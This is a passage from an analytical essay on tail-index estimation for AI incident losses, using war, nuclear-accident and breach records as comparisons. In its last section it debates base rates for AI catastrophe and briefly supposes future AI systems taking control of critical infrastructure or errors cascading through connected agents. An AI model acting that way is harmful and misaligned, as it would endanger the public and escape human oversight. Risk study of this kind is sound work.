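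If an analyst used these counts as severities, with 5,000 conversations in each of the two composites and one in each of the other ten entries, the Hill estimate at k = 11 would be 1.55. That implies an infinite mean, although no single event involved more than one conversation.

Deleting the composites would fix the tail estimate but make the total less accurate. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures and other sources to estimate that about 4 million such conversations took place in the United States in 2025. The composites are therefore closer to the true scale than the individual cases are, so it is better to move them to a separate list than to discard them.

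Road accidents raise the same problem. One AIID entry covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal crashes. If the analyst treated this entry as one event, it would be among the deadliest in the database. If some of the crashes also have their own entries, the analyst would count those deaths twice.

### Errors, events of another kind, and genuine extremes

A value far above the rest may be an error, an event of another kind, or a genuine extreme from the same tail. Trimming discards its size in all three cases, but the consequences depend on which it is.

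Trimming rightly excludes an erroneous entry from the estimate, as it did with the unit error in the ten-loss sample. Correcting the entry is better, because its true size then contributes to the estimate.

A record made up mostly of individual frauds may also include an event with a different cause, such as the failure of a model that thousands of companies use. Trimming that event can improve the estimate for fraud. But the estimate then no longer describes the whole record, and the trimmed event may be the only evidence of how the worst losses happen.

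If the value is a genuine extreme, trimming can hide the case that matters most. Trimming a fixed number of losses does not bias the estimate in an exact Pareto tail. But a test that trims only when the largest loss looks too large lowers the estimate on average, because it removes genuine extremes from the samples that contain them. If the tail becomes heavier at the top, the bias can be severe.

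The choice between the trimmed estimate and the Hill estimate can affect the result more than any other decision in the analysis. If the $3,317 million loss in the ten-loss sample is a typing error, the trimmed estimate implies that about one in 4 million losses above the threshold is more than a thousand times the threshold. If the loss is real and belongs to the same tail, the Hill estimate implies about one in 450. An analyst can't tell from the ten numbers alone which estimate is right and has to read the source.

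### Mixing unlike harms

Even a record without errors can give a misleading estimate if it combines harms with different tails. If 95% of losses above $1 million come from fraud with γ = 0.4 and 5% come from platform failures with γ = 1, the Hill estimate with a $1 million threshold approaches the weighted average of the two values, 0.43.

That average describes neither kind of loss. It implies that about one loss in 9 million exceeds $1 billion, but the true share is about one in 20,000, almost 500 times as high. Nearly all losses that large are platform failures, which also make up more than 60% of losses above $10 million. But a sample of 100 losses would include only about five platform failures, and a robust estimator might give those five little weight because they fit the main pattern poorly.

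It is safer to estimate a separate tail for each type of harm and then add the exceedance probabilities, each multiplied by how often that type occurs. Five platform failures are far too few for a reliable estimate of γ, but the analyst can report that limitation, whereas the pooled estimate of 0.43 would look trustworthy because of its small standard error.

### Change over time

The mix of AI incidents also changes from year to year. Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the most common cause of generative AI incidents, and that most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. They contrast this with Velázquez et al.'s analysis of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, in which most of the harm was not malicious and fell on users. The *Public Health Lens* study found that deepfake incidents in the AIID were rare until 2022 and surged in 2023. A record that runs from 2015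 to 2026 therefore combines quite different sets of harms.

If losses become more frequent, or all of them double in size, a Pareto tail keeps the same γ above a sufficiently high threshold. Doubling every loss still makes very large losses more common, by a factor of 2^(1/γ), which is four when γ = 0.5. An old record can therefore give the right tail index but understate the current risk.

To check whether γ has changed over time, the analyst can split the record by date and compare the estimates from the two halves. With 50 large losses in each half and a γ of 0.5, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.1. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 would matter a great deal for the largest losses, but it is only one standard error, so the analyst couldn't distinguish it from chance. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found no significant time trend in the γ of bank losses, but AI has probably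 changed faster than banking did.

The most recent months may also be incomplete. In the *Public Health Lens* study, reports on self-driving incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the event, whereas the median delay for deepfakes after 2021 was one day. The newest part of a record will therefore contain too few of the slowly reported incidents, and an analyst who splits the record by date could mistake this shortage for a change in the tail.

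### Auditing the record

An analyst can't remove all these problems, but can show how much they matter. A reasonable procedure is:

1. List the entries to check: the largest ones, any that a trimming test flags, possible duplicates, and any that combine several cases.
2. Have two people read the sources for each entry independently. They should record the amount, the currency and unit, whether the loss is confirmed or only alleged, and how many separate events it covers.
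3. Correct errors, merge duplicates, and move composite entries to a separate list unless the sources give amounts for the individual events.
4. Analyse events of another kind separately, and keep every confirmed extreme in the analysis of its own group.
5. Report the estimate with and without the entries that remain in doubt, for several values of k and δ.

The reviewers should classify each entry before anyone calculates its effect on γ. Otherwise they would be tempted to look harder for faults in losses that produce an unwelcome result.

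They should also check a random sample of entries below the threshold. Checking only the largest entries finds exaggerated losses but misses large losses recorded as small, so the audit would push the estimate down.

Suppose the reviewers of the ten-loss sample can't determine whether the largest loss was $3.317 million or $3,317 million. The table gives the estimate of γ for each treatment of that loss. The estimates in the columns with nonzero δ come from reversing the selective-reporting formula, assuming the same δ applies to every loss in the sample.

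| Treatment of the disputed loss | δ = −0.5 | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept at $3,317 million | 2.60 | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| Counted, but its size ignored | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Corrected to $3.317 million | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

If the larger figure is right, the estimated mean is finite only when δ is above about 0.12, but if the smaller figure is right, it is finite for every δ in the table.

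## What can a few severe incidents say about far larger ones?

Suppose that an audit has left 20 accurate losses above a threshold, that they come from an exact Pareto tail, and that the Hill estimate of γ is 0.7. The best guess is then that one in 19,000 losses above the threshold is more than 1,000 times the threshold. But the standard error is 0.7/√20, or 0.16, so the usual 95% interval for γ, 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from 0.39 to 1.01. The probability of a loss that large is about 2 in 100 million at the lower end of the interval and 1 in 1,000 at the upper end, so it is uncertain by a factor of more than 40,000 even with accurate losses and an exact Pareto tail.

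The usual interval is an approximation, and a rough one for 20 losses, so the table uses the exact distribution of the Hill estimator for Pareto data, again with an estimate of 0.7.

| k | 95% interval for γ | Probability that a loss above the threshold exceeds it a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.47 to 1.15 | 1 in 2.3 million to 1 in 410 |
| 50 | 0.54 to 0.94 | 1 in 360,000 to 1 in 1,500 |
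| 100 | 0.58 to 0.86 | 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 3,100 |
| 500 | 0.64 to 0.77 | 1 in 47,000 to 1 in 8,300 |

It takes roughly 280 large losses to narrow the range of probabilities to a factor of ten. The range is wide because the thousandfold loss lies far outside the data. With 20 losses and a γ of 0.7, the largest is typically about ten times the threshold, so the thousandfold loss is about a hundred times larger than any on record.

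### The Weissman formula

An insurer often has the reverse question: what size of loss has a given small probability p? Gösgens and colleagues trace the standard answer to Weissman (1978). With n incidents in the record and the k largest in the estimate, it is

x(p) = X(n−k) · [k/(np)]^γ̂

About k/n of all incidents exceed the threshold X(n−k), so a loss with probability p is k/(np) times rarer than one that just passes the threshold. In a Pareto tail, a loss that is m times rarer is m^γ times larger.

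Suppose the 20 losses come from a record of 200 incidents and the threshold is $10 million. For the loss that only one incident in 100,000 exceeds, k/(np) is 10,000, and the formula gives $10 million × 10,000^0.7, or $6.3 billion. The estimate ranges from $770 million to about $380 billion over the exact interval for γ.

The error in γ̂ adds a standard error of about log[k/(np)] · γ/√k to the logarithm of the result, so the uncertainty grows steadily as p gets smaller. Gösgens and colleagues mention later work that reduces the bias by using one k for the threshold and another for γ. This can improve the formula, but it cannot add to the limited information about γ in 20 losses.

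### Bias, robustness and the type of tail

These intervals allow for random error but not for bias. If the bias is one standard error, a 95% interval contains the true γ only about 83% of the time, and if it is two standard errors, about 48%. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026) compared several kinds of interval in simulations and found that their coverage depended largely on the bias of the underlying estimator.

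The bias correction depends on ρ, the speed at which the tail approaches the Pareto form. The study notes that in an established method by Beirlant and colleagues, the estimate of ρ does not converge to the true value as the sample grows. Beirlant and colleagues therefore capped the estimate at −0.5, and the variance of the corrected estimate depends on that cap. An analyst who reports a bias-corrected interval should also report such settings.

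Robust estimators are also less precise. For γ = 0.7, the basic density power estimator has an efficiency of about 92% when α = 0.1 and 54% when α = 0.5. At α = 0.5, 20 losses are about as informative as 11 would be with the Hill estimator, and the usual interval widens from 0.39–1.01 to 0.28–1.12. Trimming one loss reduces precision much less, leaving an efficiency of 95%.

Dropping the assumption of a Pareto-type tail increases the uncertainty far more. A generalized Pareto fit to the same 20 losses would have a standard error of about 0.38, and an estimate of 0.7 would have an interval from −0.05 to 1.45. That interval includes all three types of tail, so the analyst could not rule out a maximum possible loss.

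### Erring on the safe side

Someone who designs a dam or sets an insurance reserve may prefer overestimating a risk to underestimating it. Gösgens and colleagues studied how to limit the chance of underestimating it, using the Pareto exponent 1/γ. If an estimate of the exponent is 20% too high, the estimated probability of a loss at least x times the threshold is too low by a factor of x^(0.2/γ), which is about seven when x = 1,000 and γ = 0.7.

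Their remedy is to choose a margin θ between 0 and 1 and divide the Hill estimate by 1 − θ. They prove that the probability of still underestimating γ shrinks roughly like e^(−k·f(θ)) as k grows, where

f(θ) = −θ − log(1 − θ)

With θ = 1/3, an estimate of 0.7 becomes 1.05. For exact Pareto data, the enlarged estimate has about a 5% chance of being too low when k = 20 and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance when k = 100.

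Fixing θ at 1/3 biases the estimate, which converges to one and a half times the true γ however long the record becomes. In the example, this bias raises the estimated probability of the thousandfold loss from 1 in 19,000 to about 1 in 720.

Gösgens and colleagues also prove that, among estimators that use the same k largest losses and do not depend on the unit of measurement, none can match this simple rescaling's rate of protection with a smaller bias. A rescaled Pickands estimator gives less protection at the same bias. They found one estimator that does better than the simple rescaling in theory, but it depends on the unit of measurement.

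They contrast their approach with earlier work by Blanchet and colleagues (2020), who looked for the worst-case tail among all distributions within a set distance of a fitted one. If distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, the worst-case tail is heavier than any Pareto tail. An estimate that cautious can be useless, whereas the margin θ has a clear and limited effect.

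An AI insurer or a regulator can sensibly base a reserve on a conservative estimate. A researcher who compares AI with other risks should also report the unadjusted estimate, because comparing a deliberately high number for AI with a neutral one for floods would mislead readers. The guarantee also does not cover selective reporting, which can lower the estimate in ways that no choice of θ accounts for.

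### Borrowing information from elsewhere

If one type of harm has only 20 large losses, an analyst can try to use data from other types. In the simplest case, several independent sources provide estimates of the same quantity. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, start from the textbook solution, which weights each estimate by one over its variance.

That rule needs a small change for tail indices. Suppose three types of AI harm have 20 large losses each and Hill estimates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The standard error of a Hill estimate is proportional to the estimate itself, so the lowest estimate looks the most precise and gets the most weight. The weighted average is 0.62. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates is better because they all have a standard error of about 1/√20. Converted back from the logarithmic scale, the average is 0.68, with an interval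 from 0.53 to 0.88.

The interval is much narrower than the one from 20 losses alone, but it assumes that all three harms have the same γ. If they do, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so the data are consistent with the assumption but don't give it much support. Cunen and Hjort also discuss random-effects models, in which each source's true value varies around a common mean. Each type of harm then has its own γ, and its estimate moves only part of the way towards the average. However, three types are too few to estimate how much the true values vary.

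Their general method is to study each source separately, convert each result into a log-likelihood, and add these up. One example combines 11 trials of drugs that limit bleeding after childbirth. Six reported the average blood loss, while the other five reported only how many women lost more than 500 ml. The five could not determine the effect in millilitres by themselves, but they improved the combined estimate. Counts of AI losses above $1 million and $100 million could supplement a set of exact amounts in the same way.

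Prior information from another field can have a larger effect. With an inverse gamma prior for γ, a standard choice, the Bayesian estimate is a weighted average of the prior value and the Hill estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks that AI losses resemble cyber losses, takes a prior value of 1.5 from them, and gives it the weight of ten observations. With 20 AI losses and a Hill estimate of 0.7, the Bayesian estimate is (10 × 1.5 + 20 × 0.7)/30, or 0.97. The thousandfold loss is then about 15 times as likely as under the Hill estimate alone. Most of that change comes from the analogy with cyber losses, so the analyst has to defend the analogy and show the result without it.

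### War deaths and the limit of world population

Researchers have estimated tails from several seriously flawed disaster records. For *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb collected data on 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 331 conflicts above 25,000 deaths and estimated γ at 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12.

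A γ of 1.5 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb handle this limit with a transformation. Let L be the threshold, H the world population (7.2 billion in 2015) and Y the deaths in a conflict, rescaled to today's population. They replace Y with

Z = L − H · log[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

For conflicts far below the limit, Z is almost the same as Y. A war that killed 1% of humanity would have a Z of 1.005%, and one that killed half would have a Z of 69%. Z grows without limit as Y approaches H, so they fit an unbounded Pareto-type tail to Z and then transform the result back, which gives a finite mean for Y.

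Above a threshold of 145,000 deaths on the rescaled data, this mean is 36.9 million per conflict, compared with 17.7 million for the recorded conflicts. Increasing H to 9 billion raises the mean only to 40.4 million. The correction works well here because world population is known. With γ near 1.6, the mean grows roughly like H to the power 0.37. The largest possible AI loss in dollars might be uncertain by a factor of 1,000, which would make the mean uncertain by a factor of about 13.

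Many of the death counts are rough guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, range from 8 to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb drew each conflict's deaths at random between its lowest and highest estimate, and γ changed only in the later decimals. They also removed up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold at random, 100,000 times, and γ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the samples. They argue that their conclusions would hold even if a third of the data were missing. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which contains a later version of the study, adds that the tail exponent is much less noisy than the observed mean.

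This stability is not surprising in a sample of 331, because an error by a factor of 4.5 in one death toll, as for An Lushan, changes a Hill estimate by only log(4.5)/331, or 0.005. But random errors and gaps are easier to handle than systematic ones, and the tests do not cover a tendency of chroniclers to exaggerate the largest wars more than the small ones. Cirillo and Taleb address selective gaps by arguing that historians are unlikely to have missed a war with a million deaths, at least in Europe, Asia and Africa. When they used only conflicts after 1500, the estimate fell slightly, to 1.41.

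The definition of a single event is another weak point. Historians have grouped decades of separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions or the Hundred Years' War. Cirillo and Taleb considered splitting any conflict longer than 25 years, but found no good reason to choose 25 years over 17.

### Is the long peace a change?

No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Some scholars see this "long peace" as evidence that large wars have become less likely. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the long peace could be due to chance, using Correlates of War data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset found a power-law exponent of 1.53 for the density, which corresponds to a Pareto exponent of 0.53 and a γ of about 1.9.

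Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To simulate a world in which nothing changed, Clauset kept the starting years of all 95 wars and drew each war's size at random from the whole list. A period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940 appeared in 62% of the simulated histories. The present pattern would have to continue for about 100 more years to become statistically significant.

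Clauset's result does not show that the risk stayed the same. As Clauset acknowledges, 95 wars give the test little power, so it can rule out only a dramatic change. Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar view from the gaps between wars. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths were 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied widely, so six decades without one are weak evidence about whether the risk changed.

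Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, came to a different conclusion from the same collection. They modelled the sizes of all 95 wars, not just the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely year for a change in the distribution, with smaller wars afterwards. But the date is uncertain. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) used a larger collection and found some evidence of a decline from 1947.

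Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, object to the Correlates of War data, which for the nineteenth century count a war between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. As a result, the data include no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes that century look more peaceful than it was. They used Project Mars instead, which has 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. At the rate before 1950, about 82 wars would have started between 1951 and 2011. Only 49 did, and the probability of so few at that rate is below 1 in 10,000.

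For the larger half of the wars, those with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, the probability is about 3%. For still larger wars, the evidence becomes ambiguous. Spagat and colleagues calculate that even around this median size, their test has less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% decline. Their strongest results are therefore about how often wars start.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Spagat and colleagues find a clearer decline when they divide deaths by world population. Clauset objects that this assumes violence grows in proportion to population. He also argues that population has grown so much that dividing by it would make almost any series appear to fall. Other critics point out that better military medicine saves soldiers who would once have died, so deaths can fall without a decline in fighting. Spagat and colleagues count those saved lives as part of the decline.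 An AI incident record could raise similar questions, such as whether to divide harm by the number of users.

All sides in this debate accept that war sizes have a very heavy tail, but two centuries of data have not settled whether that tail has changed. It would probably also take many years of incident records to show that a new safety law had made the worst AI incidents rarer.

### Nuclear accidents in dollars

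Nuclear accidents have an official severity scale, the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), with levels from 1 to 7. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) estimated the tail from accident costs rather than INES levels. They searched news reports, regulatory filings and other published sources for accidents that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in damage. For each of 174 events, they added up the costs of damaged property, clean-up, evacuation, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death.

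They then used these costs to test the scale. Each INES level is meant to represent about ten times the severity of the one below, measured in radiation, not money. Cost rose by a factor of only about 2.7 per level, and levels 3 and 4 did not differ measurably. By extrapolation, the 2011 Fukushima disaster would rate between 10 and 11, but the scale stops at 7. Only 72 of the 174 events had an INES score, and the share scored was 74% in Western Europe but 20% in North America. A tail estimate from INES levels would have missed the most important feature, the gap between Fukushima and all the other events.

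Wheatley and colleagues used a threshold of $20 million because records of smaller events are less complete. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the median cost fell from $283 million for events before 1980 to $77 million for later ones, but the tail became heavier. For the 59 events after 1980, they estimated a Pareto exponent of about 0.55, or a γ of 1.8. The exponent stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 for every threshold from $20 million to $1 billion, which is good evidence that the Pareto form fits. The p-value of 0.015 overstates the evidence for a change in 1980, because they seem to have looked at the data before choosing that year.

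From this tail and a rate of about one event a year, they calculated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. They warn that the uncertainty is tremendous. Fukushima cost roughly $166 billion, about 8,000 times the threshold. With a simple Pareto tail and 59 events, the average wait for such an accident could be between about 40 and 500 years from sampling error in the exponent alone.

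The expected cost of nuclear accidents depends on how expensive the worst possible accident would be, which nobody knows. The average yearly cost is about $1.5 billion if Fukushima is the worst possible accident, but about $5.5 billion if an accident could be ten times as expensive.

Some nuclear experts reject this kind of analysis because the industry changes its reactors and procedures after each serious accident, so past accidents may not represent future ones. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers still find stable patterns, even though people and firms also learn from their losses. Their data partly support both sides, because the tail changed around 1980 and then remained stable for more than 30 years.

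### Dragon kings

A "dragon king" is an extreme event larger than expected from the tail fitted to the other events, usually because some mechanism amplifies it. Wheatley and colleagues looked for dragon kings using the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, which measures released radiation. The scale is logarithmic and has no upper limit, like the Richter scale for earthquakes.

Fifteen events were large enough for the analysis. Eleven had magnitudes up to about 5, and their amounts of radiation fit a Pareto tail. The other four (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 Kyshtym disaster in the Soviet Union) had magnitudes between 7 and 8, and no event fell between the two groups. A model with a separate group for the largest events fitted better than a single tail (p = 0.04) and placed each of the four in that group with a probability of at least 94%. A plausible explanation is that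 beyond a certain point, one failure causes the next and operators lose control.

The evidence from costs is weaker. Tests of whether the three most expensive accidents were outliers gave p-values of around 0.1, and Wheatley and colleagues largely kept the Pareto model. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) applied further tests to the same kind of data. It found that the shape of the tail among the top 20 events weakened these tests, but still concluded from the radiation and cost data together that the largest accidents are dragon kings.

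These tests work much like the trimming test for outliers, but an analyst who suspects a dragon king treats the flagged value as the most important event in the record instead of removing it as a possible error. Removing the four radiation disasters would leave a well-behaved tail that predicts almost no events like Chernobyl. AI systems could plausibly have a similar threshold, for example if an error spreads through many connected agents before anyone can stop it, and a record of small, contained incidents would not reveal that threshold.

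### Data breaches

Breach records count the people or accounts whose data were exposed. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) found that thefts of personal data follow a power law above about 70,000 identities, with a Pareto exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1, or a γ of about 1.4. The study also found that the stretched exponential, a more flexible family of curves, was unnecessary above this threshold but fitted better below it.

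A later study, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019), reached a different conclusion about the far end of the tail. For hacks since 2014, it found that a log-normal tail and a Pareto tail with an upper cutoff both fit well, and that the data were not enough to distinguish them. Neither is the unlimited Pareto tail of the earlier study. The two fits also differ in γ, which is 0 for a log-normal and negative for a tail with a sharp cutoff.

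Breach size must have an upper limit, which the 2019 study puts in the tens of billions of records. The study also found that the largest hacks had grown significantly over the years, whereas breaches from lost equipment or insiders had not. Pooling all types and years would mix a growing tail with stable ones.

The 2008 estimate implies that about one in 800 breaches above its threshold would expose more than a billion identities. The largest breach in its data was little more than 1,000 times the size of the smallest, so this figure extrapolates beyond the data by perhaps a factor of ten. Breaches of more than a billion identities have since occurred, which is encouraging but not a clean test of the estimate, because hacks as a whole became larger in the meantime.

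### Inside and outside the range of the data

| Record | Part used for the tail | γ | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, years 1 to 2015 | 331 above 25,000 deaths | 1.5 | Unreliable counts, and separate wars under one name |
| Interstate wars, 1823 to 2003 | 51 with at least 7,061 battle deaths | 1.9 | Which wars to include, and whether the pattern changed |
| Nuclear accidents after 1980 | 59 above $20 million | 1.8 | Changing reactors, and whether the largest are dragon kings |
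| Identity thefts, 2008 study | Above about 70,000 identities | 1.4 | Log-normal or cut-off tail in later data |

The war and nuclear estimates are the most credible. They use severity measured as an amount, so the data include how much larger the largest event is than the next. They also use only events above a size at which the record is reasonably complete, and they cover decades or centuries. The two war estimates use different collections and define a war death differently, yet they differ by only about 1.3 standard errors.

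These records also needed less extrapolation than an AI record would. Clauset's data already include an event more than a thousand times the threshold, since the Second World War was about 2,400 times the threshold. A very heavy tail also narrows the uncertainty. With 50 events, the 95% range for the probability of a thousandfold event spans a factor of about 7 if γ is 1.9, but more than 200 if γ is 0.7.

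Even a long record gives little guidance about events larger than any it contains. The forum post *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fitted 111 types of distribution to annual conflict deaths, as a share of world population, in the worst tenth of the years from 1400 to 2000. Conflicts killed about 1% of humanity in the worst year, so extinction would be only a hundred times larger. The median estimate of the annual chance of extinction was zero, the generalized Pareto gave 0.035%, and the 95th percentile was 5%. The author rejects the 5% estimate because humanity would almost certainly not have survived the six centuries in the data at that rate.

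The author prefers a Pareto tail fitted to only the 32 worst years, which gives an annual probability of about 1 in 100 billion. Fitting the tail to nearly half of the years gives about 1 in 10,000. Which years are the 32 worst depends on a correction for missing conflicts, based on figures that Peter Brecke, who collected the conflict data, called "not much better than a wild-assed guess". The worst years fall in the early seventeenth century with the correction and in the two world wars without it. The choice of curve and k and Brecke's guess therefore matter far more here than the sampling error in γ.

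## Do past incidents tell us anything about catastrophic AI harm?

The calculations in the previous section assumed that the same process produces small and large events. For AI, this assumption is the main point in dispute. Some people treat a tail fitted to past events as a base rate that must constrain any estimate of catastrophe. Others expect an AI catastrophe to happen in a way that the record doesn't cover.

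### A base rate as a check on intuition

The case for base rates comes from research on forecasting. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff cites Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more realistic than forecasts based on the details of the current case. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

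In an online exchange, a commenter used power laws fitted to battle deaths per war to dispute a forecast of human extinction from AI. Another participant had put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 30% and the chance of superintelligent AI within ten years at 20%. The commenter multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within about ten years. With the power laws' average exponent of 1.60, only 10^(−1.6), or 2.5%, of disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. A 6% chance of extinction would therefore imply a 239% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity, which the commenter called impossibly high.

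We can read the 239% as an expected 2.39 disasters in ten years, with about a 91% chance of at least one. That is possible but hard to believe. The exponent is a more serious problem. The war studies in the previous section found Pareto exponents of about 0.53 to 0.67, while the commenter's 1.60 is close to the 1.53 that Clauset reported for the density. If the commenter's figure is also a density exponent, the correct value is one lower, 0.60, and the 239% becomes about 24%. Someone could then believe in a 6% chance of extinction without contradiction.

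The participant who had given the 30% estimate objected to using a power law at all. This participant thought superintelligent AI would most likely kill either everyone or no one, without mid-sized disasters first, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity within ten years at roughly one in 1,000. The commenter replied that the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity cannot be lower than the chance of losing everyone. That is true, but it only requires the chance of losing at least a tenth to be 6% or more, not 239%.

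The participant also argued that even someone who trusts the fitted tail should not rely on it alone. The commenter had fitted a power law to forecasts of small AI catastrophes and estimated a 0.004% chance of extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100. If someone gives that model 99% credence and gives 1% to a model in which the chance of extinction is 30%, the combined estimate is about 0.3%, some 75 times the fitted figure. The commenter thought that a power law probably overstates the chance of extinction, because the true tail must reach zero where deaths would exceed the world's population. But correcting for this would lower only the 0.004% figure, which contributes little to the combined estimate.

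### Reference classes

Freitas-Groff compared superhuman AI with several kinds of past event, called reference classes, and calculated how often each led to extinction or a lesser failure. The table gives the estimates for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | What it measures | Weighted mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
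| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Products such as cars and drugs | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | near 0 to 58.5% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

The average across the classes is about 4% with an arithmetic mean and 0.03% with a geometric mean. Individual estimates also depend heavily on how Freitas-Groff defined each class. Half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans arrived. If the class "species like humans" includes all eight great apes, the class average falls to 6.25%, because the other seven caused no known extinctions, and if it includes all 450 primates, the average falls to 0.11%.

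The estimate for inventions has a different weakness because no invention has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff used a standard prior for an unknown probability, under which n harmless inventions give an estimate of 1/(2n + 2). Ten inventions give 4.5% and a hundred give 0.5%, so the estimate depends mostly on how many inventions the analyst lists.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers with a different class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class someone has to choose to reach a high or low estimate. The exercise also gives a reason for concern that does not depend on speculation. That seems right, but the resulting range for extinction by 2070, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, is too wide to settle much.

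For AI systems to date, Freitas-Groff fitted several distributions to deaths in the AIID. The document reports no tail index, but if its Pareto curves start at one death, we can calculate γ from the probabilities it gives:

| Harm counted | Chance that a severe incident reaches 8 billion, Pareto | Implied γ | Same chance, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly killed | 1 in 205 million | 1.2 | 0 |
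| Directly or indirectly killed | 1 in 3 million | 1.5 | 0 |
| Killed or repressed | 1 in 76,000 | 2.0 | 1 in 8 billion |

The Pareto estimate varies by a factor of about 2,700 depending on the definition of harm, and the estimate in the last row varies by a factor of about 100,000 depending on the distribution chosen. Freitas-Groff calls the estimates very tenuous, since none of the distributions passed a test of fit and probably fewer than ten incidents involved deaths. Although these estimates are the closest we have to a tail index for deaths caused by AI, they should carry almost no weight.

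### Weaker systems and missing mechanisms

Freitas-Groff also doubts that damage from future systems will follow the same distribution as damage from current ones. More powerful systems can do more harm, so even a valid extrapolation from current incidents would probably be too low.

If more powerful AI multiplies every loss by the same factor, the tail index stays the same, and the hard part is estimating that factor.

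Suppose that current incidents come from fraud, faulty advice and crashes, and that a future system could also take control of critical infrastructure. The chance of a catastrophe is then roughly the sum of the chances from the old and new mechanisms, but past incidents provide information only about the old ones. Ten years without a catastrophe from the new mechanism would rule out only an annual chance above 26%, at 95% confidence. If systems capable of it had existed for just two years, the limit would be 78%.

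A severity tail fitted to other kinds of harm is not evidence that a new mechanism of harm is impossible. Still, defenders of base rates can fairly point out that anyone can invent a new mechanism and that most predicted disasters never happen, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence that a proposed mechanism could work.

### A threshold that creates its own tail

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models mathematically how an AI system could jump from causing no loss to causing a large one. In the model, the system's state depends on a control parameter c, which might be the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system. The system stays in a safe state, with zero loss, while c is below a critical value c*. If c rises above c*, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one, causing a large loss. Because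 c varies at random, it has some chance of crossing c*.

Perrier assumes that the loss Y depends on a power of c − c*, the distance past the threshold. Perrier's argument uses two versions of this assumption, and they lead to different tails.

In one version, the loss is largest just past the threshold:

Y = K / (c − c*)^r

Here K and r are positive constants. The loss exceeds y when c lies within a distance of (K/y)^(1/r) above the threshold. If c has a probability density f near c*, then for large y

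P(Y > y) ≈ f · (K/y)^(1/r)

This is a Pareto-type tail with γ = r. The parameter itself can have an ordinary distribution with an upper limit, so the jump creates the heavy tail.

Suppose c is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the threshold c* is 0.99, and the loss is $1 million divided by the distance past the threshold. Then 99% of trials cause no loss. The other 1% each cost at least $100 million, and a tenth of those cost more than $1 billion. A record of 50 trials has a 61% chance of containing no losses, in which case no tail estimator could detect the danger.

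In the other version, the loss grows with the distance past the threshold, as K · (c − c*)^r. A huge loss then requires an extreme value of c, so the type of tail depends on the distribution of c:

| Loss past the threshold | Distribution of c | Tail of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest just past it | Any with a positive, finite density there | Pareto-type, γ = r |
| Grows with distance | Pareto-type with tail index γ(c) | Pareto-type, γ = r · γ(c) |
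| Grows with distance | Exponential or normal | Gumbel-type, γ = 0 |
| Grows with distance | Has an upper limit | Has an upper limit |

Perrier's proof mixes the two versions. It first assumes that the distance from the threshold c* at which the loss equals y shrinks to zero as y grows, but later gives a formula in which that distance grows with y. In the first version, losses larger than y occur closer to c* than that distance, but the proof counts the values of c farther away. Taken literally, this would make the probability of a loss above y approach the whole probability of crossing c* as y grows, instead of zero.

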